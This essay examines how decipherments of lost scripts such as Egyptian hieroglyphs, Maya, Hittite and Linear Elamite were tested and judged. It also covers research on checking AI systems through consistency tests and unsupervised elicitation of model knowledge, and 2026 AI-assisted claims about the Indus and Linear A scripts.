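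In Greek the names are *Ptolemaios* and *Kleopatra*. If the signs stood for sounds, the square that begins Ptolemy's name had to be fifth in Cleopatra's, and it was. The lasso was third in Ptolemy's name and fourth in Cleopatra's, and the lion was fourth in Ptolemy's and second in Cleopatra's. A vulture appeared in both places where Cleopatra's name has an *a*.

The *t* did not match. Ptolemy's name has a half-circle there and Cleopatra's has a hand. Champollion proposed that both signs stood for *t*, much as English can write the same sound with *c* or *k*. With only two names, this could have been an excuse. He then tried his values on a cartouche from Karnak:

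| Place | Sign | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vulture | *a* | Cleopatra |
| 2 | Lion | *l* | Both names |
| 3 | Basket | ? | New sign |
| 4 | Folded cloth | *s* | Ptolemy |
| 5 | Reed | *e* | Cleopatra |
| 6 | Water | ? | New sign |
| 7 | Hand | *t* | Cleopatra |
| 8 | Mouth | *r* | Cleopatra |
| 9 | Door bolt | ? | New sign |

The result, *al?se?tr?*, looks very much like *Alksentrs*, for Alexandros, the Greek form of Alexander. The hand also stands exactly where the *t* belongs.

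Champollion had 12 different signs from the first two names. If he had assigned each sign one of 12 sounds at random, the six known signs in the new cartouche would have matched six particular sounds about once in three million tries (12^6). Even if he would have accepted any of a thousand combinations of name, spelling and cartouche, random values would have produced a match only about once in 3,000 tries.

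The three new signs added nothing to this test, because he chose their values to complete the name. Two of them also stood for sounds he already had signs for, *k* and *s*. He had to check all three elsewhere. The water sign, for example, also appears where the *n* belongs in Queen Berenice's name.

In September 1822 Champollion found that his sound values worked in names from long before Greek rule in Egypt. One cartouche had a sun disc, an unknown sign and two signs for *s*. The Coptic word for "sun" is *re*, so if the unknown sign was *m*, the name was *Re-m-s-s*, or Ramesses. Another cartouche had an ibis, the bird of the god Thoth, followed by the same unknown sign and an *s*. Reading the unknown sign as *m* again gave Thutmose.

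Champollion read both names correctly, but the value *m* he gave the unknown sign was wrong. In 1837 Richard Lepsius, a German Egyptologist, explained that many hieroglyphs stand for two or three consonants. The unknown sign is *ms*, and scribes often added an *s* after it to remind readers how it ended. Champollion had read this reminder as a separate letter, which supplied the *s* missing from his value for the sign.

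In 1866, 34 years after Champollion's death, Lepsius also found a much longer text for testing the system. It was a decree that Egyptian priests had issued at Canopus in 238 BC, carved on a stone at Tanis in hieroglyphs, a cursive Egyptian script and Greek. The hieroglyphic text was nearly complete, unlike the one on the Rosetta Stone, much of which is missing. Read with the values and grammar that scholars had worked out by then, the hieroglyphs agreed with the Greek, down to a rule that added a day to the calendar every four years. Translators could look at the Greek, so the test was not blind. But by 1866 nobody could change the reading of a common sign to suit this stone without spoiling the readings of many other texts.

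### The Rohonc Codex

Gábor Tokai and Levente Király read the Rohonc Codex as a religious text in an artificial language, and they had no Greek translation to help them. Earlier solvers had taken the language for Old Hungarian, vulgar Latin, early Romanian or Sanskrit. According to Láng, Tokai and Király first used repeated passages to put the loose pages back in order. They then compared the biblical illustrations with patterns that recur at the start of chapters, and identified the names of the four evangelists. Next, they worked out the digits from the Bible stories and assigned meanings to other groups of signs by trial and error.

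In 2018 they stated their main rule: "We demand that one symbol signify one thing". They allowed exceptions only with supporting evidence. Without a rule like this, a solver could turn any text into a plausible prayer, just as one can turn any text into a list of nouns.

Láng believes Tokai and Király mainly because words learned in one part of the codex make other parts readable. The numbers also match the Gospels: five loaves and two fish, twelve baskets, ten thousand talents, a hundred denarii. A story that Tokai and Király used to work out a digit can't confirm that digit, but the digit must then work in every other story. For example, the talents and the denarii both belong to the parable in which a servant whose master forgives him a huge debt refuses to forgive a small one.

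Tokai and Király also found the Lord's Prayer, two prayers to Mary, and the verses in Matthew about good and bad trees. In the Latin Bible, a good tree bears good fruit and a bad tree bad fruit, while a good tree cannot bear bad fruit, nor a bad tree good fruit. With G for "good" and B for "bad", the order is GGBBGBBG. If two words filled the eight places at random, the chance of this pattern, with either word first, would be 1 in 128.

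But the verses make just as much sense if we swap "good" and "bad" throughout. We can tell from the pattern that the two words behave like opposites, but we need the Gospel to tell which one comes first.

Some doubts about the solution remain. One group of signs can mean "we", "man" or "you", another can mean "I am" or "you are", and a third "yours" or "ours". A sentence with all three groups has twelve possible readings (3 × 2 × 2), which differ in who is speaking to whom. The first publication got a mixed reception. Tokai and Király consider the core of their reading beyond doubt, but Láng acknowledges that nobody can calculate how certain it is, whereas Shannon's formula allows such a calculation for a cipher.

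A reader can also easily fill in a gap in a familiar prayer without noticing. A passage with no source in the Bible would be a harder test. The online dictionary of the codex lists every occurrence of each word, so anyone who doubts a meaning can check whether it makes sense in all of them.

### Four wrong signs in a correct decipherment

Hieroglyphic Luwian shows how long a mistake can last in a decipherment that works. People in what is now Turkey and northern Syria carved these inscriptions in the second and early first millennia BC. Scholars worked out much of the script in the 1930s. In 1946 archaeologists at Karatepe, in southern Turkey, found a long bilingual in Luwian and Phoenician that confirmed most of their work. They could translate many of the inscriptions fairly well, and yet they had the wrong sounds for four very common signs:

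| Sign number | Old value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 209 | *a* | *i* |
| 210 | *ā* | *ia* |
| 376 | *i* | *zi* |
| 377 | *ī* | *za* |

David Hawkins, Anna Morpurgo Davies and Günter Neumann made the case for the new values in the early 1970s. Some of the best evidence came from storage jars at Altıntepe, a site in eastern Turkey that was once part of the kingdom of Urartu. Somebody had marked the jars' capacity in Luwian hieroglyphs, using an Urartian unit called the *terusi*. The old value of sign 377 gave the reading *turui*, and the new one gave *turuza*.

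The bilingual text had not exposed the mistake because it mainly showed what words meant. Scholars knew which word meant "this" and could translate it correctly whether they pronounced it *ī* or *za*. They also made the same mistake everywhere, so each word always looked the same.

But the mistake did hide which language they were reading. Scholars already knew Luwian from cuneiform tablets, where "this" begins with *za-* and many plurals end in *-nzi*. The old values had removed these resemblances, and many scholars called the language of the inscriptions "Hieroglyphic Hittite". With the new values, the language was clearly a close relative of the Luwian on the tablets.

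### Checking an AI system's answers against each other

Even when nobody can tell whether an AI system's answer is right, a tester may be able to show that two of its answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. The tester looks for related questions whose true answers must satisfy a known rule. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

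Fluri and his co-authors started with chess, where programs already play far better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. Someone who could never judge the rating itself can still see that it should not change when the board is rotated, provided there are no pawns and no castling. The table shows how often Leela's ratings of two equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount:

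| Change to the position | Positions tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate was 0%.

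Serious contradictions were rare, so a tester who tried a few hundred random positions would probably have found none. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not mean there are no bugs. A program that deliberately searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, on questions about the future. Its forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but they missed by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases. When the researchers told it to write out the opposite question and answer both together, this fell to 2.9%. But the instruction didn't make GPT-4 more consistent in general, since large differences between its answers to reworded versions of the same question became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3%.

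### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured whether consistency goes with accuracy. They scored contradictions by how much money a gambler could make from them. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A gambler who sells it a one-dollar ticket on each party at those prices collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. (The actual score uses a more elaborate market, but the idea is the same.)

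They tried ten such checks on a range of models, using questions whose outcomes were already known. Averaged over all the checks, the more consistent models forecast better, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 on two sets of questions. The most informative check used conditional probabilities. If a model gives A a 50% chance, and gives B a 40% chance if A happens, it should give a 20% chance to both happening. Contradictions on this check had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with forecasting error. For the check on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

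Paleka and his co-authors then built a forecaster that generated related questions, answered them, and adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. As they acknowledge, the original correlation probably arose in part because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

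A forecaster can pass several of the checks without knowing anything. For example, one that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself on opposites or reworded questions. It fails the conditional check, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%, which may help explain why that check is more informative. But a forecaster with a complete but false picture of the world could pass all ten, since the rules of probability only require its beliefs to be consistent with each other.

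### Putting a translation out of order

One way to check a translation from an unknown language is to see whether its parts fit together. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes such a test for a machine that translates whale calls into English. The machine translates a conversation one turn at a time, without seeing the other turns. A judge then compares the translation in its original order with a shuffled version and picks the more natural one. If the machine makes up each turn, the judge should pick the original order only about half the time.

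The test used languages that people can already translate. Fifteen OpenAI models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with few texts online, one paragraph at a time. GPT-5 compared the original paragraph order of each translation with ten random orders, and saw each pair twice, with the options swapped the second time. On ordinary English articles, it had picked the right order 96% of the time.

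Paradise and colleagues then compared the shuffle scores with scores from GPT-4, which could see the English version of each article. The correlation was 0.54 for individual translations and 0.96 when they averaged the scores for each translating model. For sentences in ten invented languages, it was 0.78. So the test is good at ranking translators, but much less reliable for judging a single translation.

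The test can score a good translator too low or a bad one too high. If cows kept repeating "I'm here. Where are you?", even a perfect translator would score near chance, because the order hardly matters. And if every segment began with a rising number, a translator that understood only the numbers could get a perfect score. A more worrying case for decipherment is a translator that swaps two words everywhere, such as "mother" and "daughter", because the conversation might still make more sense in order than out of order.

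The translator must also work on each part separately. Kircher could see the whole obelisk, so he could have invented a connected story that made sense only in the original order. The test would be little use on the Indus seals, because most inscriptions are only a few signs long and nobody knows of any order in which to read the seals.

### When can texts alone settle the meaning?

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when a translator could learn a language without parallel texts. They illustrated the idea with three Welsh sentences about what animals eat. *Bwytaodd* occurs in all three, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, and in the English sentences only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is probably "shark". The remaining words can be inferred from which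 animal eats which.

They then proved a limit on the error in a simplified world of this kind. Leaving out a constant factor, the error is at most

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things the known language can describe, r is how many of them the unknown language describes, and m is the number of sentences available. The variable d is the average number of relations per thing, and α measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two languages agree about the world.

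More text makes the second part smaller but leaves the first part unchanged. If two animals have the same relations to all the others, no number of sentences about those relations will show which word belongs to which animal. A language with more relations has fewer such pairs, but if α halves, d must be four times as large to keep the first part the same. This is discouraging for scripts with short, formulaic texts, though the formula describes an artificial model and nobody can use it to calculate the odds for a real script.

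Short sequences can also make a method look better than it is. In *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences*, Ferrer-i-Cancho, Hobaiter and colleagues (2026) considered programs that work out which calls or gestures in a sequence belong together. Nobody knows the right structure for another species' sequences, but the researchers could calculate how well pure guessing would do.

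A structure for n units has n − 1 links, out of n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A random guess therefore gets 2/n of the links right on average, which is all of them for two units, half for four, and a tenth for 20.

Because chimpanzee sequences are so short, guessing gets more than 79% of the links right on average, compared with 51% for geladas, a kind of monkey, and about 13% for human sentences. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues conclude that any program better than guessing must be fairly accurate for chimpanzees. This holds if each sequence has one correct structure and all structures are equally likely, but the score is high mostly because short sequences leave few chances for error. Without the sequences of one or two units, guessing gets about 56% of the chimpanzee links right.

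### Using coherence to find the answers

Some researchers go further and use consistency to get answers out of a model, in the hope that the most coherent set of answers will be the true one. Collin Burns and his co-authors introduced an early version, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave a model the same question with each possible answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded its internal activity for both. They then trained a simple detector to turn this activity into probabilities, without telling it any right answers. For each pair, training minimised

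[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. Burns and his co-authors expected this to find truth because they thought few other features inside a model would be so consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can get a perfect score. For example, a detector could give "yes" a probability of one if the question has an even number of letters and zero otherwise, and do the reverse for "no". Both parts of the formula would be zero, even though the detector's output doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

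The proof shows only that such detectors exist, so Farquhar and his co-authors ran experiments to see whether training would find them. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The detectors' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many detectors sorted the reviews by the added word. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of an expert named Alice, the detectors learned to predict her opinion. Farquhar and his co-authors suspect that later methods will also fail to distinguish what a model knows from what a character in the text believes.

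Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that logical consistency is not enough. Their method, internal coherence maximization, also looks for answers that the model can predict from one another. Suppose the model must label four statements as true or false. Two say that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same comparisons between cheating on a programming test and writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label the statements, but only four are logically consistent, because exactly one statement in each pair must be true. Two of those four treat lying and cheating alike, which makes their labels easier to predict from one another. The model then chooses between these two by what it already associates with the word "harmless".

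The new method did much better than contrast-consistent search:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual people's judgements for the third. On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the method was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people, so it can bring out an ability that people lack. But when Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with the sun.

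These tasks may also have been unusually easy for such methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) created harder tasks, in which something else stood out more than truth. In one, political statements could be sorted by factual accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods did well when prompted for leaning and badly when prompted for accuracy, because they sorted by leaning in both cases. Canavan and colleagues did not run the full method of Wen's group, but they included a related method that takes less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. No method did reliably well on their tests, and combining several helped only partly.

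In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why such methods work when they do. They define coherence as the probability a model assigns to a whole set of answers. They prove that, among a broad class of methods that favour simple sets of answers, the best guaranteed accuracy comes from measuring simplicity with the model whose probabilities most closely match the process that produced the true answers. Searching for coherence works because the model has already learned roughly what true answers look like; the search itself adds no new facts.

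That is a reasonable assumption for school maths, where the training data contains many correct solutions, but for the Indus script the data contains a century of failed proposals. The readings a model rates as most coherent may just be the theory that appears most often in its training data.

### How many wrong answers are consistent?

Suppose a model answers ten unrelated yes-or-no questions and their ten opposites. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible sets of answers. If the model gives the same answer to a question and its opposite, one of those answers must be wrong. Rejecting every set with such a contradiction leaves 1,024. One of these is right about everything and another is wrong about everything, so consistency alone doesn't prove that the model's answers are correct.

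In a lost script, even a contradiction may not be the solver's mistake. Scribes made errors, and many writing systems have several signs for one sound, as Champollion found with *t*. A critic who rejected every reading with an exception would have rejected Champollion's. Exceptions are more credible if they also work elsewhere, as the hand sign did in Alexander's name, than if each new text needs new ones.

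Outside evidence can rule out some of the consistent sets of answers, and it rules out more when the answers are closely connected. If somebody tells us the answer to one of the ten unrelated questions, 512 sets remain, and we have learned nothing about the other nine. In a script, one secure name can fix half a dozen signs that recur in hundreds of other words. Champollion could get so far from the names Ptolemy and Cleopatra because a Greek text gave him the names and their signs recurred in other words. An AI system's consistent reading of the Indus seals would also rely on recurring signs, but nobody has yet found an equivalent of the Greek text.

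## How often did the experts judge wrongly?

Most people can't test a decipherment themselves, so they ask whether specialists accept it. Nobody knows how often specialists get this wrong. Calculating a rate would require a full list of the readings specialists have judged, and whether each was correct. Historians mostly write about the famous mistakes, and hardly anyone records the crank proposals that specialists rightly rejected. The famous cases of Maya writing, Hittite and Linear Elamite were selected because they are interesting, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

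Experts can reject most of the true readings and still be right in nearly all of their rejections. Suppose people propose 1,000 readings, of which five are true, and experts reject three of the true ones and all 995 false ones. They have missed 60% of the true readings, but only 3 of their 998 rejections, or 0.3%, are wrong. The fact that experts once laughed at someone who was right is therefore very weak evidence that another solver they reject is right.

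### Maya writing

The Maya of southern Mexico and Central America carved texts on stone monuments and painted them in folding books, four of which survive. By the early twentieth century, scholars could read the dates but little else. They had a list of signs from the 1560s, when Diego de Landa, a Spanish friar, asked a Maya man to write out his alphabet. Several scholars tried to read the books with Landa's alphabet and got nonsense, so most of their colleagues dismissed the list.

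In 1952 Yuri Knorozov, a young researcher in Leningrad who had never seen a Maya ruin, argued that the man had written syllables. Landa had read out the Spanish names of the letters, and for *b*, which Spanish speakers call *be*, the man wrote the sign for the syllable *be*. Since most Maya words end in a consonant, Knorozov proposed that scribes wrote a short word with two syllable signs and left the last vowel silent.

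For example, two signs accompany a picture of a turkey, and the first is Landa's *cu*. A Maya word for turkey is *cutz*, so the second sign should be *tzu*. Knorozov could test that value on the signs with a picture of a dog. They begin with the same *tzu*, followed by one of Landa's signs for *l*, which he read as *lu*. This gives *tzu-lu*, and *tzul* is an old Maya word for dog.

Eric Thompson, an English archaeologist, was the leading authority on the inscriptions. He believed that the signs stood mostly for words and ideas, and that the monuments dealt with the calendar, the stars and the gods. He attacked Knorozov's article in 1953 and kept up his opposition until he died in 1975.

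The first of Thompson's beliefs to be proved wrong was the one about subject matter. Tatiana Proskouriakoff, who had trained as an architect and made reconstruction drawings of the Maya city of Piedras Negras, noticed that its monuments stood in groups, each beginning with a carving of a figure seated in a raised niche. The texts in each group marked one date with a sign that specialists called the "upended frog" and a date one to three decades later with a sign they called the "toothache". No group covered more time than a human life. In 1960 she concluded that each group belonged to one ruler, and that the frog marked his birth and the toothache the day he took power.

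She didn't have to pronounce any signs to show this, and anyone who could read the dates could check it. Thompson accepted her argument, although it contradicted what he had taught for decades. The American traveller John Lloyd Stephens had guessed as early as 1841 that the monuments recorded history, but he had no way to show it.

The evidence for Knorozov's syllables took longer to build up. In the 1960s David Kelley, one of his few early supporters in North America, used the method to read a name at Chichén Itzá as Kakupacal, a warrior named in colonial chronicles. Researchers also found that scribes had spelled the same word in several ways. At Palenque they wrote the name of Pakal ("shield"), a king who died in 683, sometimes with a picture of a shield and sometimes with three signs read as *pa-ka-la*. They wrote *balam* ("jaguar") as a jaguar's head, as *ba-la-ma*, or as the head with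 one of the syllables attached as a hint.

These substitutions work like a small bilingual text. The picture gives the meaning and the syllables give the sound, and anyone with a dictionary of a Maya language can check that the two match. A solver has little room to force a match, because the scribe chose to substitute one spelling for the other.

At a meeting in Palenque in 1973, researchers worked out much of the city's list of kings. By 1979, when specialists held a conference on phonetic signs in Albany, New York, most researchers in the field accepted that the script spelled out sounds. In 1987 David Stuart used substitutions to establish a series of new syllables. Specialists had accepted Proskouriakoff's history within a few years, but they took about 27 to accept Knorozov's phonetics. Before then, they had wrongly accepted Thompson's account of what the monuments recorded and rejected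 Knorozov's largely correct account of how scribes spelled.

### Which of the objections were good?

Thompson had some good reasons to doubt Knorozov. Many of Knorozov's readings were wrong, and he had sometimes confused one sign with another. His rule that the silent vowel repeats the vowel before it had many exceptions, which he could not explain. Landa's list had also misled everyone who had tried it before. A specialist who said in 1953 that most of the readings were unproven would have been right.

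Thompson listed mistakes and rejected the whole approach, but mistakes in some sign values did not refute the idea that the signs were syllables. Champollion also gave a common hieroglyph the wrong value, and his system was still accepted. It would have been more useful to ask whether the turkey and the dog could be a coincidence, and how many more pairs like them the books contained.

Other reasons had nothing to do with the evidence. The Soviet journal had introduced Knorozov's article as a triumph of Marxist method over bourgeois scholarship. Thompson's reply was also political, and he hoped for the sake of the free world that Soviet military research was as poor as Knorozov's work. Few of his colleagues could read Russian, and many simply trusted him, so their agreement added little to his judgement.

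### Hittite

In 1902 the Norwegian scholar Jørgen Knudtzon studied two letters found in Egypt, which a pharaoh and a king in what is now Turkey had exchanged in the fourteenth century BC. The scribes had used ordinary cuneiform, so he could pronounce the words, but nobody knew the language. Other royal letters opened with fixed greetings, so he could guess what some phrases meant. Where he expected "may it be", he found *estu*, which resembles the Latin *esto*. He concluded that the language belonged to the Indo-European family, which includes Latin, Greek, Sanskrit and English.

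Nearly all specialists rejected this, and Knudtzon himself backed away from it. He was right, as became clear after German excavators began to dig up thousands of tablets in the same language at the Hittite capital in 1906. In 1915 Bedřich Hrozný, a Czech scholar working in Vienna, announced that he could show it was Indo-European. His most famous example is a sentence that contains the Sumerian sign for bread:

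*nu* BREAD*-an ezzatteni watar-ma ekutteni*

A sentence that mentions bread probably also mentions eating, and *ezzatteni* resembles the German *essen*, "to eat". *Watar* looks like "water". Hrozný translated the sentence as "Now you will eat bread and drink water."

A few similar words are weak evidence that two languages are related, because any two languages share some by chance. Hrozný had better evidence from grammar, where whole sets of verb endings and pronoun forms matched those of other Indo-European languages, which is unlikely to happen by chance. He overstated some of the resemblances between words, and others corrected him in the 1920s, but he was right that the language was Indo-European.

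The specialists of 1902 had a reasonable case for calling Knudtzon's idea unproven, since he had only two letters, but not for calling it false. Knudtzon seems to have withdrawn it more because of his colleagues' reaction than because of any new evidence, yet people tend to dismiss a claim once its author withdraws it.

Hrozný later announced that he could read the Indus script and the scripts of Crete, including Linear B, and he found Indo-European languages in those too. He chose many of the signs' sound values by looking for similar shapes in other scripts, from Egyptian to Phoenician. Specialists did not accept these readings, and Ventris's decipherment showed that Hrozný's reading of Linear B was wrong.

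His success with Hittite was a poor guide to these later attempts. He could already pronounce Hittite and only had to find out what kind of language it was, but on the Indus seals he had to guess the sounds as well, which gave him far more freedom to find what he was looking for. He was not the only one to go wrong this way. Robinson remarks that a successful decipherer sometimes moves on to other scripts and becomes a crank.

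### Linear Elamite

People in southern Iran wrote in Linear Elamite between about 2300 and 1880 BC. In *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing* (2022), Desset, Tabibzadeh and colleagues announced a nearly complete decipherment. By their count, earlier scholars had correctly identified only 12 signs in more than a century.

The breakthrough came from inscribed silver beakers in a private collection in London. François Desset, a French archaeologist, noticed a group of four signs on them that began with the known sign *ši* and ended with a repeated sign. This pattern fitted the name of Šilhaha (*ši-l-ha-ha*), a king known from cuneiform texts. Hammer (2025) writes in *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world* that Desset then found the name of Eparti, probably Šilhaha's father, and had five new sign values within 15 minutes.

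Elamites also wrote their language in cuneiform, which scholars can pronounce, and later kings repeated some of the same formulas. For example, a cuneiform prayer that a rebellion be suppressed has *pet lahakna*, and two of the beakers have *pe-t la-ha-k-na*. Two parties, who at first worked independently, read more than 30 further signs in this way. Their agreement is useful evidence, but both started from Desset's first values, so a mistake there could have misled both.

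The spelling variations are also encouraging. Some beakers spell the Elamites' name for their country *ha-ta-m-ti*, and others spell it *ha-t-ta-m-t-ti*. The same extra sign comes before both *ta* and *ti*, as one would expect if it stands for *t*. Other words have an optional *š* before *ša*. If the values were wrong, there would be no obvious reason for these extra signs to fit the syllables that follow them.

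Hammer reports that Desset can now pronounce 1,810 of the 1,863 signs in the surviving texts but understands only some of the words. Elamite has no known relatives, and scholars understand even the cuneiform texts imperfectly.

Several specialists who had no part in the proposed decipherment find it persuasive. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Have Scholars Finally Deciphered a Mysterious Ancient Script?*, Manfred Krebernik of Jena calls the case "mostly convincing", Matthew Stolper of Chicago finds it coherent and plausible, and Piotr Steinkeller of Harvard calls it "a major achievement". Others were waiting for full translations. Michael Mäder of the University of Bern, who has also worked on the script, told Qantara's *Ancient Elamite script from Iran deciphered?* that it would count as undeciphered until there was clear evidence. He counted 15 signs with a known pronunciation and 19 plausible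 suggestions.

Jacob Dahl of Oxford is the sharpest critic. He told Hammer that much of the work was "complete rubbish", and ScienceAlert reports that he is not sure the decipherment has succeeded. A determined opponent does not show that a decipherment is in trouble, since Beattie never accepted Linear B either, so it helps to look at what exactly is in dispute:

| What Desset and colleagues claim | Why others doubt it | What would help to decide |
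|---|---|---|
| The sound values are right | Much of the evidence is on objects that no archaeologist excavated | A newly excavated text that outsiders read with the values of 2022 |
| Every sign they can read stands for a sound | Dahl suspects that some signs stand for whole words | Whether supposed variants of a sign replace each other in the same words |
| The script descends from proto-Elamite, an older script of the region | Dahl sees a gap of more than 500 years between them | Texts from the gap |

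Dahl's published argument concerns the last of these claims. In *Proto-Elamite and Linear Elamite, a Misunderstood Relationship?*, he points out that scripts normally change a great deal over several centuries, yet the Linear Elamite signs resemble standard proto-Elamite ones. He suggests that scribes at Susa found old tablets and copied the shapes for a new script. He also reports that a first attempt to apply the new sound values to proto-Elamite produced little or nothing useful. If the scribes copied only the shapes, we should expect this result, and it does not count against the values in Linear Elamite.

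The dispute over word signs depends partly on how one counts the signs. Desset and colleagues number 348 shapes in their catalogue but treat many as variants, including at least five forms of *ha*. Hammer gives the resulting total as 77 signs, which is normal for a syllabary, while 348 would be unusually large. Desset and colleagues therefore have to show, sign by sign, that the variants are interchangeable. In Maya writing, similar questions were settled by cases where scribes substituted one sign for another.

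The origin of the beakers matters more than anything else on the list. Objects from outside regular excavations carry about 1,390 of some 2,000 preserved signs, or 69%, according to the counts Desset and colleagues give for each text. Tests on metal from some of the beakers indicated that they were ancient. Desset also argues that a forger could not have written coherent Elamite in a script that nobody could read. This is a strong argument if the text is coherent, and the match between the prayers suggests that it is. Dahl has separate doubts about a few tablets from Konar Sandal, but those carry only 28 signs, so leaving them out would change little.

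The team excluded one more vessel, from the art market, because its text turned out to be meaningless, and concluded that it was probably a fake. If other evidence showed it was a fake, the vessel would be a good control. But if the nonsense is the only reason to call it a fake, the team has discarded a text on which its decipherment failed.

The decipherers have begun to publish the editions that some critics were waiting for. Bibliographia Iranica's *Linear Elamite Texts from Susa* announces the first of three volumes, which appeared in 2026. It covers the texts from Susa, nearly all of which archaeologists excavated there. The second will contain the remaining texts, and the third the related royal inscriptions in cuneiform. An AFP report from April 2026, quoted in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear Elamite, part 2* (2026), says that Desset has now worked on 45 inscriptions, up from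 about 40 in 2022. The newer ones could test the decipherment if someone outside the team reads them with the published values, without adjusting them. For now, it seems reasonable to believe most of the sound values, treat the translations as provisional, and leave open whether the script contained word signs.

### What do the experts know?

The linguist Marc Zender, quoted in Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026), says a decipherment needs five things: enough text, a known type of script, a language that scholars know or can reconstruct, a clue such as a bilingual text, and knowledge of the culture, such as the names of its people and places. Specialists supply much of that cultural knowledge. Desset could recognise *ši-l-ha-ha* only because he knew which kings to look for.

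Specialists also know what a text is likely to be about. Robinson explains why scholars could expect the Linear B tablets to be accounts before anyone could read them. The tablets contained numerals and pictures, the scribes had written on cheap clay without much care, and excavators had found the tablets in what was clearly a palace archive. Anyone who translated them as epic poetry would have had to explain all this evidence. Chadwick thought that the least surprising explanation of an inscription was usually the right one.

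Thompson had this kind of knowledge too, and it misled him. The parts of the inscriptions that scholars could read were mostly dates, so he expected the rest to be about time and the heavens. If an AI system had given him a correct translation of the Piedras Negras monuments in 1950, he would have read about kings being born and taking power, and he would probably have rejected the translation. A false translation about star gods would have seemed more plausible to him.

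An expert's sense of what is plausible is therefore least reliable when an AI system has found something the expert doesn't know. The expert can still check facts that don't depend on any theory of what the text means. For example, an epigrapher can tell whether a mark on the stone is a sign or a crack, whether two carvings show the same sign, and whether a king's name appears in other records. A system that has processed every published photograph may have more information about the corpus than any person, but somebody still has to examine the object when a photograph is unclear.

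Thompson changed his mind about the history when Proskouriakoff showed him a pattern in dates he could already read. Without that pattern, he would have had no way to check a correct translation.

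## What do the AI decipherment claims of 2026 show?

Every week Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gets emails from people who believe they have deciphered the Indus script. The BBC's *A million-dollar challenge to crack the script of early Indians* describes them as engineers, IT workers, retirees and tax officers. In January 2025 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu offered a million dollars for a decisive solution. People with a theory can now ask an AI assistant to write code that tests it on the whole corpus. Two claims made with AI help attracted wide attention in 2026: Siva Raj's reading of the Indus seals as Tamil, and Tom Di Mino's reading of Linear A as a Semitic language.

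### Why the Indus signs are so hard to read

The standard 1977 catalogue of Indus inscriptions lists 2,906 inscribed objects and 417 different signs. A typical inscription has only about five signs. No one has found a bilingual inscription, and nobody knows what language the carvers spoke. Many scholars favour an early Dravidian language, from the family that includes Tamil, while others favour a relative of Sanskrit. Sinha and Ashraf (2025) complain that would-be decipherers often choose languages known only from after the Indus civilisation ended. The oldest Sanskrit dates from about 1500 BC, at least 500 years after many of the seals. One of the two researchers once reviewed a manuscript that switched between four modern languages of southern India, so its author could choose from four dictionaries for every sign.

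The signs may not be writing. Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued this in 2004, and Nair's *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (2026) lists their four main reasons. The inscriptions are too short for sustained language, they contain no long repeated formulas, many signs occur only once, and the signs are distributed much like heraldic emblems.

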